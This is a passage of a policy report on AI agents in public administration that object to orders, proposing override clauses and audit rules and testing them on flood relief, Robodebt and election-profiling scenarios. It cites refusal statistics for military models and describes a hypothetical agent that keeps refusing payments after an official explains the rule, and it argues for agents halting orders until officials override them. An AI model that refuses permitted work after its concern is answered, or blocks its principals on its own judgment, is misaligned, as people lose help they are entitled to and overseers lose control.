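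If the benefits agent had refused to issue any debt notices because its supplier dislikes debt collection, the ban would have applied. When the agent cites section 14 of the Benefits Act, it relies on a statute, not on anyone's discretionary policy. But no statute requires the supplier to build an agent that checks statutes, so the agency's lawyers could argue that the checking is itself supplier policy and that the ban covers every objection it produces. The supplier could answer that the licence covered only lawful purposes and that these notices are unlawful. A court might take a year to decide, so a drafter who wants to ban only refusals based on supplier policy should expressly exempt legal objections.

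GSA dropped both provisions after criticism from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the 17 June revision limited the government's licence to the purposes set out in each contract or order. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a departure from the ordinary purchasing regulations that lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes a formal rule. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe the final text and mention no ban on refusals.

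The final version of the clause gives agencies another way to get around an objection. The June draft let the government suspend use of a system until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. FedScoop reports that the government can now suspend use "at any time". An agency could therefore stop using an agent on the day the agent objects and give the work to another one.

### When the contract is silent about a halt

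GSA's standard terms for commercial software require a supplier that thinks an agency has broken their agreement to keep performing while it pursues the dispute (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The rule doesn't fit well when an AI agent halts a batch of notices, because the supplier has made no complaint and may not know that its agent has stopped. The agency could still argue that the halt amounts to a suspension of service.

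OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after the designation of Anthropic, raises a similar question. The terms OpenAI disclosed allow "any lawful use", but the company also says it keeps control of a "safety stack", the monitoring and filters that can block a request. Tillipman considers it unresolved which term prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. She thinks the technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they can prevent misuse as it happens, while a contract dispute takes months or years.

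A government that wants its AI to object should provide for objections in the purchase contract. The contract could say that when the AI records an objection to an order, the order is suspended until officials answer or override the objection, and that supplying an agent that objects is not a breach. Without such terms, a cautious supplier would train the agent to object as little as possible. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to keep a record of government queries that their models decline. The agency should ask for a copy, since refusals by a supplier's filter may not appear in the agent's own log.

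### Whether a supplier may limit lawful public action

The government's case is based on accountability. The White House describes a military chain of command that runs from voters, through the president they elect, to the soldier. Company executives are not in that chain, so they should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. NSPM-11 therefore tells agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A commander would have good reason to distrust a product that its maker could switch off mid-operation. If a lawful use of AI is too dangerous to continue, Congress can ban it for every supplier.

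The government can also point to evidence that models are too cautious. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Models often refused legitimate questions about violence, terrorism or military technology, and the highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 per cent. A model that refuses such questions can't help a soldier who needs to know how a bomb works in order to avoid it. However, the study tested questions rather than orders, so its results are weak evidence of how often a model wrongly calls an order illegal.

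This is a strong argument against supplier policies that are stricter than the law, and a minister should be free to avoid those policies without signing an override. The argument is much weaker against an objection that the order is illegal, because "any lawful use" doesn't specify which uses are lawful. Tillipman observes that the government interprets that phrase first, and is often its only interpreter at the moment of use.

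OpenAI's amended terms, for example, say the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks for patterns in foreign phone calls and the answer names 300 people in Ohio. Tillipman notes that the word "intentionally" leaves room to argue whether such incidental results count. The White House promises never to use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, but it could keep that promise under its own interpretation of the law and still do things critics consider illegal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

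A supplier has no better claim to settle such disputes than the government does. If the minister overrides the agent, her reading of the Benefits Act prevails for a time, under her name, and a court can test it. If she replaces the agent, her reading still prevails, but nobody has to state it.

### Rules for changing the system

The most useful rule would attach an objection to the order rather than to the agent that raised it. If the agent has halted 8,700 notices, they should stay halted, even if another system takes over the work, until officials answer the objection, override it or withdraw the order. The agency then gains nothing by moving the batch to a rival product or an old mail-merge program. The halt should also cover true repeats of the order. Otherwise, the manager could cancel this batch and order an identical one from the new system.

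A drafter should also treat removing an objection as an override. If officials make or request a change that would let through a kind of order the agent has already stopped, someone entitled to override the objection should sign for the change, publish it and give it an expiry date. The rule should apply based on the change's effect, because officials can always find a respectable purpose, such as speed, and a supplier may weaken the agent without being asked. If the supplier acted alone, the minister needn't sign for its decision, but the old objection should stand until somebody answers it.

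This rule narrows the earlier one about new models, which ends an override if the new version doesn't object and lets the agency proceed without one. The agency should be able to proceed without an override only if the new version can explain why the old objection was wrong, for instance by citing a tribunal ruling that allows averaging. If the new version doesn't address section 14, the minister still needs her override.

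Retraining is a poor way to carry out an override. If the supplier trains the agent to accept averaging in March, the agent will still accept it on 12 June, the day after the override expires. It may also have learned to accept other doubtful calculations that nobody meant to approve. A signed permission that the agent checks before it releases a batch leaves its judgement intact and expires with the override. If the agency does retrain the agent, it should keep the old version so that it can restore it.

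Each change to the agent's refusals needs its own entry in the override register. The entry should state what changed, who asked for it and which past objections the agent no longer raises. This requirement should cover changes to instructions, filters and triggers as well as retraining, since any of these can stop the agent from objecting. NSPM-11 already requires an official to approve outside changes to the military's AI systems, and that official could write the entry.

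The final GSA clause provides part of this. FedScoop reports that a supplier must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. This helps an agency whose supplier changed the product quietly, but an agency that asked for the change already knows about it, so the supplier should tell the auditor too. Seven days is also long enough for the agency to send every notice in the batch. The March draft was better on replacements. It asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. An auditor could use that time to run both versions on the same orders. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait, but the agency can hold the batches that the old version stopped until the auditor has tested the new one.

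Changing suppliers can also destroy the record. MeriTalk reports that suppliers must securely delete government data when a contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. This protects privacy, but the data can include the agent's written objections. If the only copy of the warning about section 14 is on the supplier's computers, the agency could erase it by letting the contract end. The auditor's copy of the log guards against this, but the agency should also keep the original order and files so that someone can rerun the test.

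### Telling a correction from an evasion

Some agents object too much, and the agency should be able to fix them. But a fall in the number of objections doesn't show whether the supplier has corrected the agent or just silenced it. Suppose an auditor keeps 100 past objections, of which reviewers found 30 sound and 70 mistaken, and runs two proposed versions of the agent on the orders that prompted them. All the figures are invented. The last row assumes that officials override nothing and that wrongly sending a batch is nine times as harmful as wrongly halting it.

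| | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken objections still raised, out of 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Sound objections still raised, out of 30 | 30 | 28 | 4 |
| Share of its objections that are sound | 30% | 74% | 29% |
| Total harm, in units of one mistaken halt | 70 | 28 | 244 |

Both new versions drop 60 of the 70 mistaken objections, so the supplier could truthfully advertise either as 86 per cent less obstructive. Version A has become better at telling good orders from bad ones, but Version B objects less to everything and does more than three times as much harm as the version it would replace. At these stakes, losing one sound objection cancels the benefit of dropping nine mistaken ones, so a version that drops 60 mistaken objections is an improvement only if it loses no more than six sound ones (6 × 9 = 54).

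The auditor can make this comparison only if the file contains sound objections. A test of only legitimate requests, like the veterans' questions, would give a perfect score to a model that never refused anything. The file should also include bad orders that the old version missed, since a new version might catch them. The supplier shouldn't see the file, because it could train the agent to pass those 100 cases but fail on new ones. The auditor should also change names and amounts between tests, and run each case several times because an agent may answer the same question differently each time.

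How the change came about is also evidence of whether it is a correction. A correction usually starts with a finding by someone other than the official whose order the agent stopped. If a tribunal rules that Regulation 9 covers the 8,700 debts, the agency can give the agent the ruling and let it reconsider. The agent can still object to a batch the ruling doesn't cover. But if the manager asks for a "less sensitive" version three days after the halt and can't name a mistake the agent made, the auditor should presume that the manager is avoiding an override. The agency can rebut that presumption with test results like version A's.

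Officials who write the tests can also use them to weed out objections. The final GSA clause lets the government assess models for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she doesn't know exactly what the phrase means and that people could read it very differently. An agency might apply the phrase to an AI that says sending debt letters at Christmas is harsh. The auditor, not the agency, should therefore decide what counts as failing a test that concerns objections.

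None of these rules covers an agency that buys a system that never objects, because there is no earlier objection to preserve. The auditor could test every candidate before purchase on the 30 orders that reviewers found to be bad, and the law could bar agencies from issuing debts with a system that stops too few of those orders. An agency could still avoid AI and calculate the debts with a spreadsheet. The recipients would then depend on a clerk to notice that the Benefits Act counts income by the fortnight and be willing to tell the manager.

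## A complete override clause tested on three cases

The model clause below combines several rules a drafter needs. It sets out who may override an AI system's objection, what they must publish and when the override ends, and it forbids replacing the system because it objects.

1. If an AI system working for a public body objects to an order, nobody may carry out the part it objects to, by any means, until the system drops the objection, a court or tribunal finds it mistaken, or officials override it.
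2. [The decision-maker] may override an objection in a signed decision that identifies it. If the legislature decides, the override needs [majority]. One override may also cover later objections that rest on the same law, method and facts.
3. The decision must give reasons for thinking the objection mistaken, or for going ahead even if it is correct. To override an objection that an order is illegal, the decision-maker must claim that the order is lawful.
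4. Nobody may override an objection that an order would kill or seriously injure someone without legal authority, remove eligible voters from the roll, alter election results, give voters false information about voting, use state powers to stop someone from standing for office, or evade the records and limits in this clause. A judge settles any dispute about whether an objection is of this kind.
5. The system must copy every objection to the auditor at once. The public body must enter every override in a public register within [time] and tell the people it affects. A judge may allow a delay to protect an operation.
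6. An override ends after [term], when the public body has carried out the order, or when a court or tribunal finds that the order is illegal, whichever comes first. The public body must then stop anything it is still doing under the override. A renewal needs new reasons and the same majority.
7. If a minister's override needs a confirming vote, members must vote even if the public body has already carried out the order. If they do not confirm it, the public body must return whatever it took from people.
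8. Courts and tribunals may rule on any objection at any time, even if the public body has dropped the case that raised it.

Someone still has to notice when an override expires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching machine-readable legal terms to an AI system and checking them each time it acts. An agent built that way could check the date before each letter and stop once the override had expired. The design still needs testing, which the paper lists among its open questions.

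The blanks can be filled in many ways. The numbers in these three settings are illustrations for a legislature of 100 members in which the government holds 54 seats.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who overrides | Legislature only | Minister alone | Minister for 14 days, then the legislature |
| Majority | Two-thirds (67 votes) | None | Ordinary (51 votes) |
| Register entry | Day of the vote | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |
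| Term | One year | 90 days | 14 days, then one year if members confirm |

### Flood relief on a Friday evening

At 6 pm on a Friday, a relief agency orders its AI agent to pay £1,000 to each of 6,000 flooded households. The agent pays 2,000 of them. It holds the other 4,000 payments because those households have no identity documents and the Relief Act requires the agency to check recipients' identities. The agent is wrong, because a regulation lets people who lost their documents sign a statement instead. The agent interprets the regulation as covering only lost passports, and it keeps objecting after an official explains the rule.

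Under setting B, a duty lawyer confirms at 7 pm that the regulation covers these households. The minister signs at 8 pm and the agency pays them within the hour. The public can read the entry by 8 pm on Sunday. Setting C works the same way that evening, but members then vote within 14 days, by which time most families will have spent the money. If members vote no, the families can keep the money, because subsection 7 makes the agency return only what it took.

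Under setting A, the legislature has to be in session. If the Speaker recalls members on Saturday, they could start debating on Monday and vote at 6 pm on Tuesday, 96 hours after the agent stopped. That would be very quick for a legislature. The government also needs 13 votes from other parties. Few members will want to block flood relief, but some might ask for something in return, such as payments to a town the flood missed.

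Australia uses a tool to decide how much home care older people receive. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the tool has often underestimated their needs, and that the staff who carry out the assessments are not allowed to correct its mistakes.

### What happened in Robodebt

The invented debt notices in this report have a real counterpart in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

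The Department of Human Services (DHS) averaged income as the invented agency does, under a similar law. It took its figures from employers' reports to the tax office. If these differed from what a recipient had declared and the recipient did not explain why, DHS demanded money back for each fortnight in which the average was too high. DHS asked about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

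DHS staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

The government received legal warnings before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* dates the first to November 2014. The table also includes one warning about accuracy, from December 2016.

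| Date | Warning | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Department of Social Services (DSS), which set benefits policy | DSS advised that the scheme would need new legislation |
| February 2015 | A briefing passed on that advice | Ministers for Social Services and Human Services | The social services minister approved further work, but the paper for Cabinet said the scheme needed no legislation |
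| December 2016 | The national body for community services wrote that averaging produced wrong debts | Minister for Human Services | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging could not prove them | DHS | DHS corrected those debts but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that the law did not permit averaging | DSS | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
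| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a Federal Court case | DHS | DHS tried to end the case by recalculating the debt, and asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government | In November it stopped raising debts on averages alone |

Officials also kept warnings from people who could have acted on them. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), a Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 on the basis of a paper that did not mention averaging. The commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had told DSS officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, and Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official,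 had left the 2014 legal advice out of a reply to the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law, and ministers relied on his report for the next two years. The government did not give up averaging until five years after the first legal warning. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that group members received about A$112 million in 2022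 and that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

### Where each setting would have exposed it

The legal warnings about Robodebt came from people, so the clause applies to it only by analogy. Suppose an AI agent had calculated the debts in the first pilot, in 2015, and objected for the same reason as the DSS lawyers.

Under every setting, the auditor would have received the objection that day, and the Ombudsman could later have compared it with what the departments told him. DSS eventually gave him the 2014 advice but claimed it concerned a different proposal. DSS could hardly have made that claim about an objection to debts the agent had just calculated.

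Human warnings need similar protection. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that ministers' budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the proposals need new legislation, and that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Under the first rule, the Cabinet committee would have seen the DSS advice. The second would have made it harder to ignore the solicitors' draft in 2018.

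Setting A would probably have stopped Robodebt during the pilot. The government would have needed 67 votes for an override, or an ordinary majority to change the law openly. Changing the law would have meant retroactively altering the rules under which people had received their benefits, and the Royal Commission was certain that this would have met opposition inside and outside parliament. But the Commission also observed that both sides of politics use anti-welfare rhetoric, so the government might have found the 13 extra votes it needed for an override.

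Under setting B, the minister could have overridden the objection within a day, even in good faith. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that the anti-corruption commission's findings support his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. A minister who believed the practice was longstanding might have seen little reason to worry about the agent's objection.

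The register would have exposed the problem by the third day, but publicity alone might not have ended the scheme. The media ran many stories about wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017, and the government still kept averaging for almost three more years. Critics then had no official document stating that averaging conflicted with the law. With the agent's objection, a debtor's lawyer could have gone to court much sooner. DHS could not have avoided a ruling by recalculating one client's debt, because subsection 8 lets the court rule on the objection anyway. Setting B would probably have shortened Robodebt by years but not prevented it.

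The 90-day term would have helped less. To keep the scheme running from September 2016 to November 2019, ministers would have had to renew the override about 13 times. At 20,000 letters a week, the agency could have sent about 257,000 in the first term.

The 48-hour deadline also depends on the people who have to meet it. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* describes an audit of how three Australian departments answered freedom of information requests. Two of them consulted their ministers' offices on 124 of 407 sampled requests, although the law does not provide for this. The third had a draft policy that staff should send out decisions on Fridays. It would be safer for the auditor to publish the entry if the agency misses the deadline.

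Setting C would have exposed the scheme in the same two days and then required members to vote on it with the objection in front of them, which the Cabinet committee did not have in 2015. A disciplined majority would probably still have confirmed the override. The one-year term would then have offered almost no protection, because DHS initially planned 866,857 reviews and could have sent that many letters in 44 weeks.

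### Profiling opposition supporters before an election

Twelve days before an election, at 9 am on a Monday, the interior minister orders a police AI agent to profile 50,000 people who have donated to the main opposition party or attended its rallies. He wants to know where they work, what they owe and whom they phone. The agent objects that the law lets the police build such profiles only of people they suspect of a crime.

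Subsection 4 doesn't cover this order, because profiling people doesn't remove them from the roll or stop anyone from standing for election. The minister can therefore try to override the objection by claiming that the order is lawful, perhaps because he expects violence at rallies.

Under setting A, he can't get an override before polling day because the legislature has dissolved for the election. He could still ask a few trusted analysts to compile the profiles by hand. That would break subsection 1, but the auditor would know only that the agent had objected.

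Under setting B he signs at 10 am, and the agent finishes the profiles by 4 pm. The register entry is due on Wednesday morning, which would give voters ten days to react. The minister will probably ask a judge to delay the entry, arguing that the work is a police operation. Even if the judge refuses, the police will already have the profiles and can copy them. News that the state is watching opposition supporters may also frighten some of them away from rallies, which may be what the minister wanted.

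Setting C allows the same profiles on the same afternoon. The 14-day period for a confirming vote ends on the Monday after the election, so members might not consider the order until the profiles have served their purpose.

### Results

| Case and setting | Time to act | Who learns of it | Votes needed | When it lapses | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood relief, A | 4 days at best | Members and the public, before payment | 67 | When the agency has paid | Families go without money while parties bargain |
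| Flood relief, B | 2 hours | Auditor at once, public within 2 days | None | When the agency has paid | The minister gets used to signing quickly |
| Flood relief, C | 2 hours | As in B, then members by day 14 | None at first, then 51 | When the agency has paid | As in B |
| Debt scheme, A | Weeks, if ever | Members and the public, before the first letter | 67 | After one year | Both main parties support it |
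| Debt scheme, B | 1 day | Auditor at once, public and debtors within 2 days | None | After 90 days, unless renewed | The minister keeps renewing until a court rules |
| Debt scheme, C | 1 day | As in B, then members by day 14 | None at first, then 51 | On day 14, or a year after members confirm it | The majority confirms it, and a year is long enough to finish |
| Profiling, A | Not before the election | Auditor at once | 67 | No override to lapse | Officials do it secretly by hand |
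| Profiling, B | 7 hours | Auditor at once, public within 2 days unless a judge allows a delay | None | When the profiles are complete | The police keep copies and supporters are afraid |
| Profiling, C | 7 hours | As in B, then members, probably after the election | None at first, then 51 | When the profiles are complete | As in B |

### The best single change to each setting

Setting A fails badly only on flood relief. Lowering the majority from 67 to 51 would not help much, since recalling members and debating take up most of the four days. Letting a minister release payments immediately when the agent's objection blocks money or help for people would be better. The 4,000 families would then wait two hours. The change would not affect the debt scheme or the profiling, because neither gives anyone money.

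A minister could also use the power to release doubtful payments in marginal districts the week before an election, so the legislature should cap the amount. Some claims will be false. If 200 of the 4,000 were, the agency would have wrongly paid out £200,000 and would have to recover it more carefully than DHS did.

Setting B needs someone outside the government to check the minister's claim that her order is lawful. The best change is to make her wait for a tribunal ruling, due within ten working days, before she overrides an objection of illegality. A duty judge could let her go ahead sooner if the order can't wait. The Solicitor-General rejected averaging in 2019, and the Federal Court then declared that averages alone could not establish a debt. A tribunal would probably have reached the same view in 2015, before DHS sent the pilot's first demands. In the profiling case, ten working days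 would run past the election, so the minister would have to persuade a judge that the police needed 50,000 profiles immediately.

The change would make flood relief slightly slower. If the duty judge took three hours to answer, the families would get their money around midnight. A mistaken objection could delay a legitimate debt collection by two weeks, which matters little when the debts are years old.

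In setting C, cutting the wait for the vote from 14 days to three would reduce the letters sent before members vote from 40,000 to about 8,600, but it would do nothing about profiles that take six hours. The tribunal ruling would therefore help most in setting C too, with the same drawback for flood relief. The confirming vote would still be useful for urgent orders, because a duty judge who has three hours on a Friday night can easily make a mistake.

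The profiling case also shows a gap in subsection 4 that a larger majority would not reliably close. Its list should include using state data to profile people because of the party they support. This addition would cause no problems in the flood and debt cases, but it would sometimes delay legitimate work. For example, if an electoral commission has to check that a new party has enough members to register, its agent might mistake the check for profiling, and the party would have to wait for a judge to rule that it isn't.
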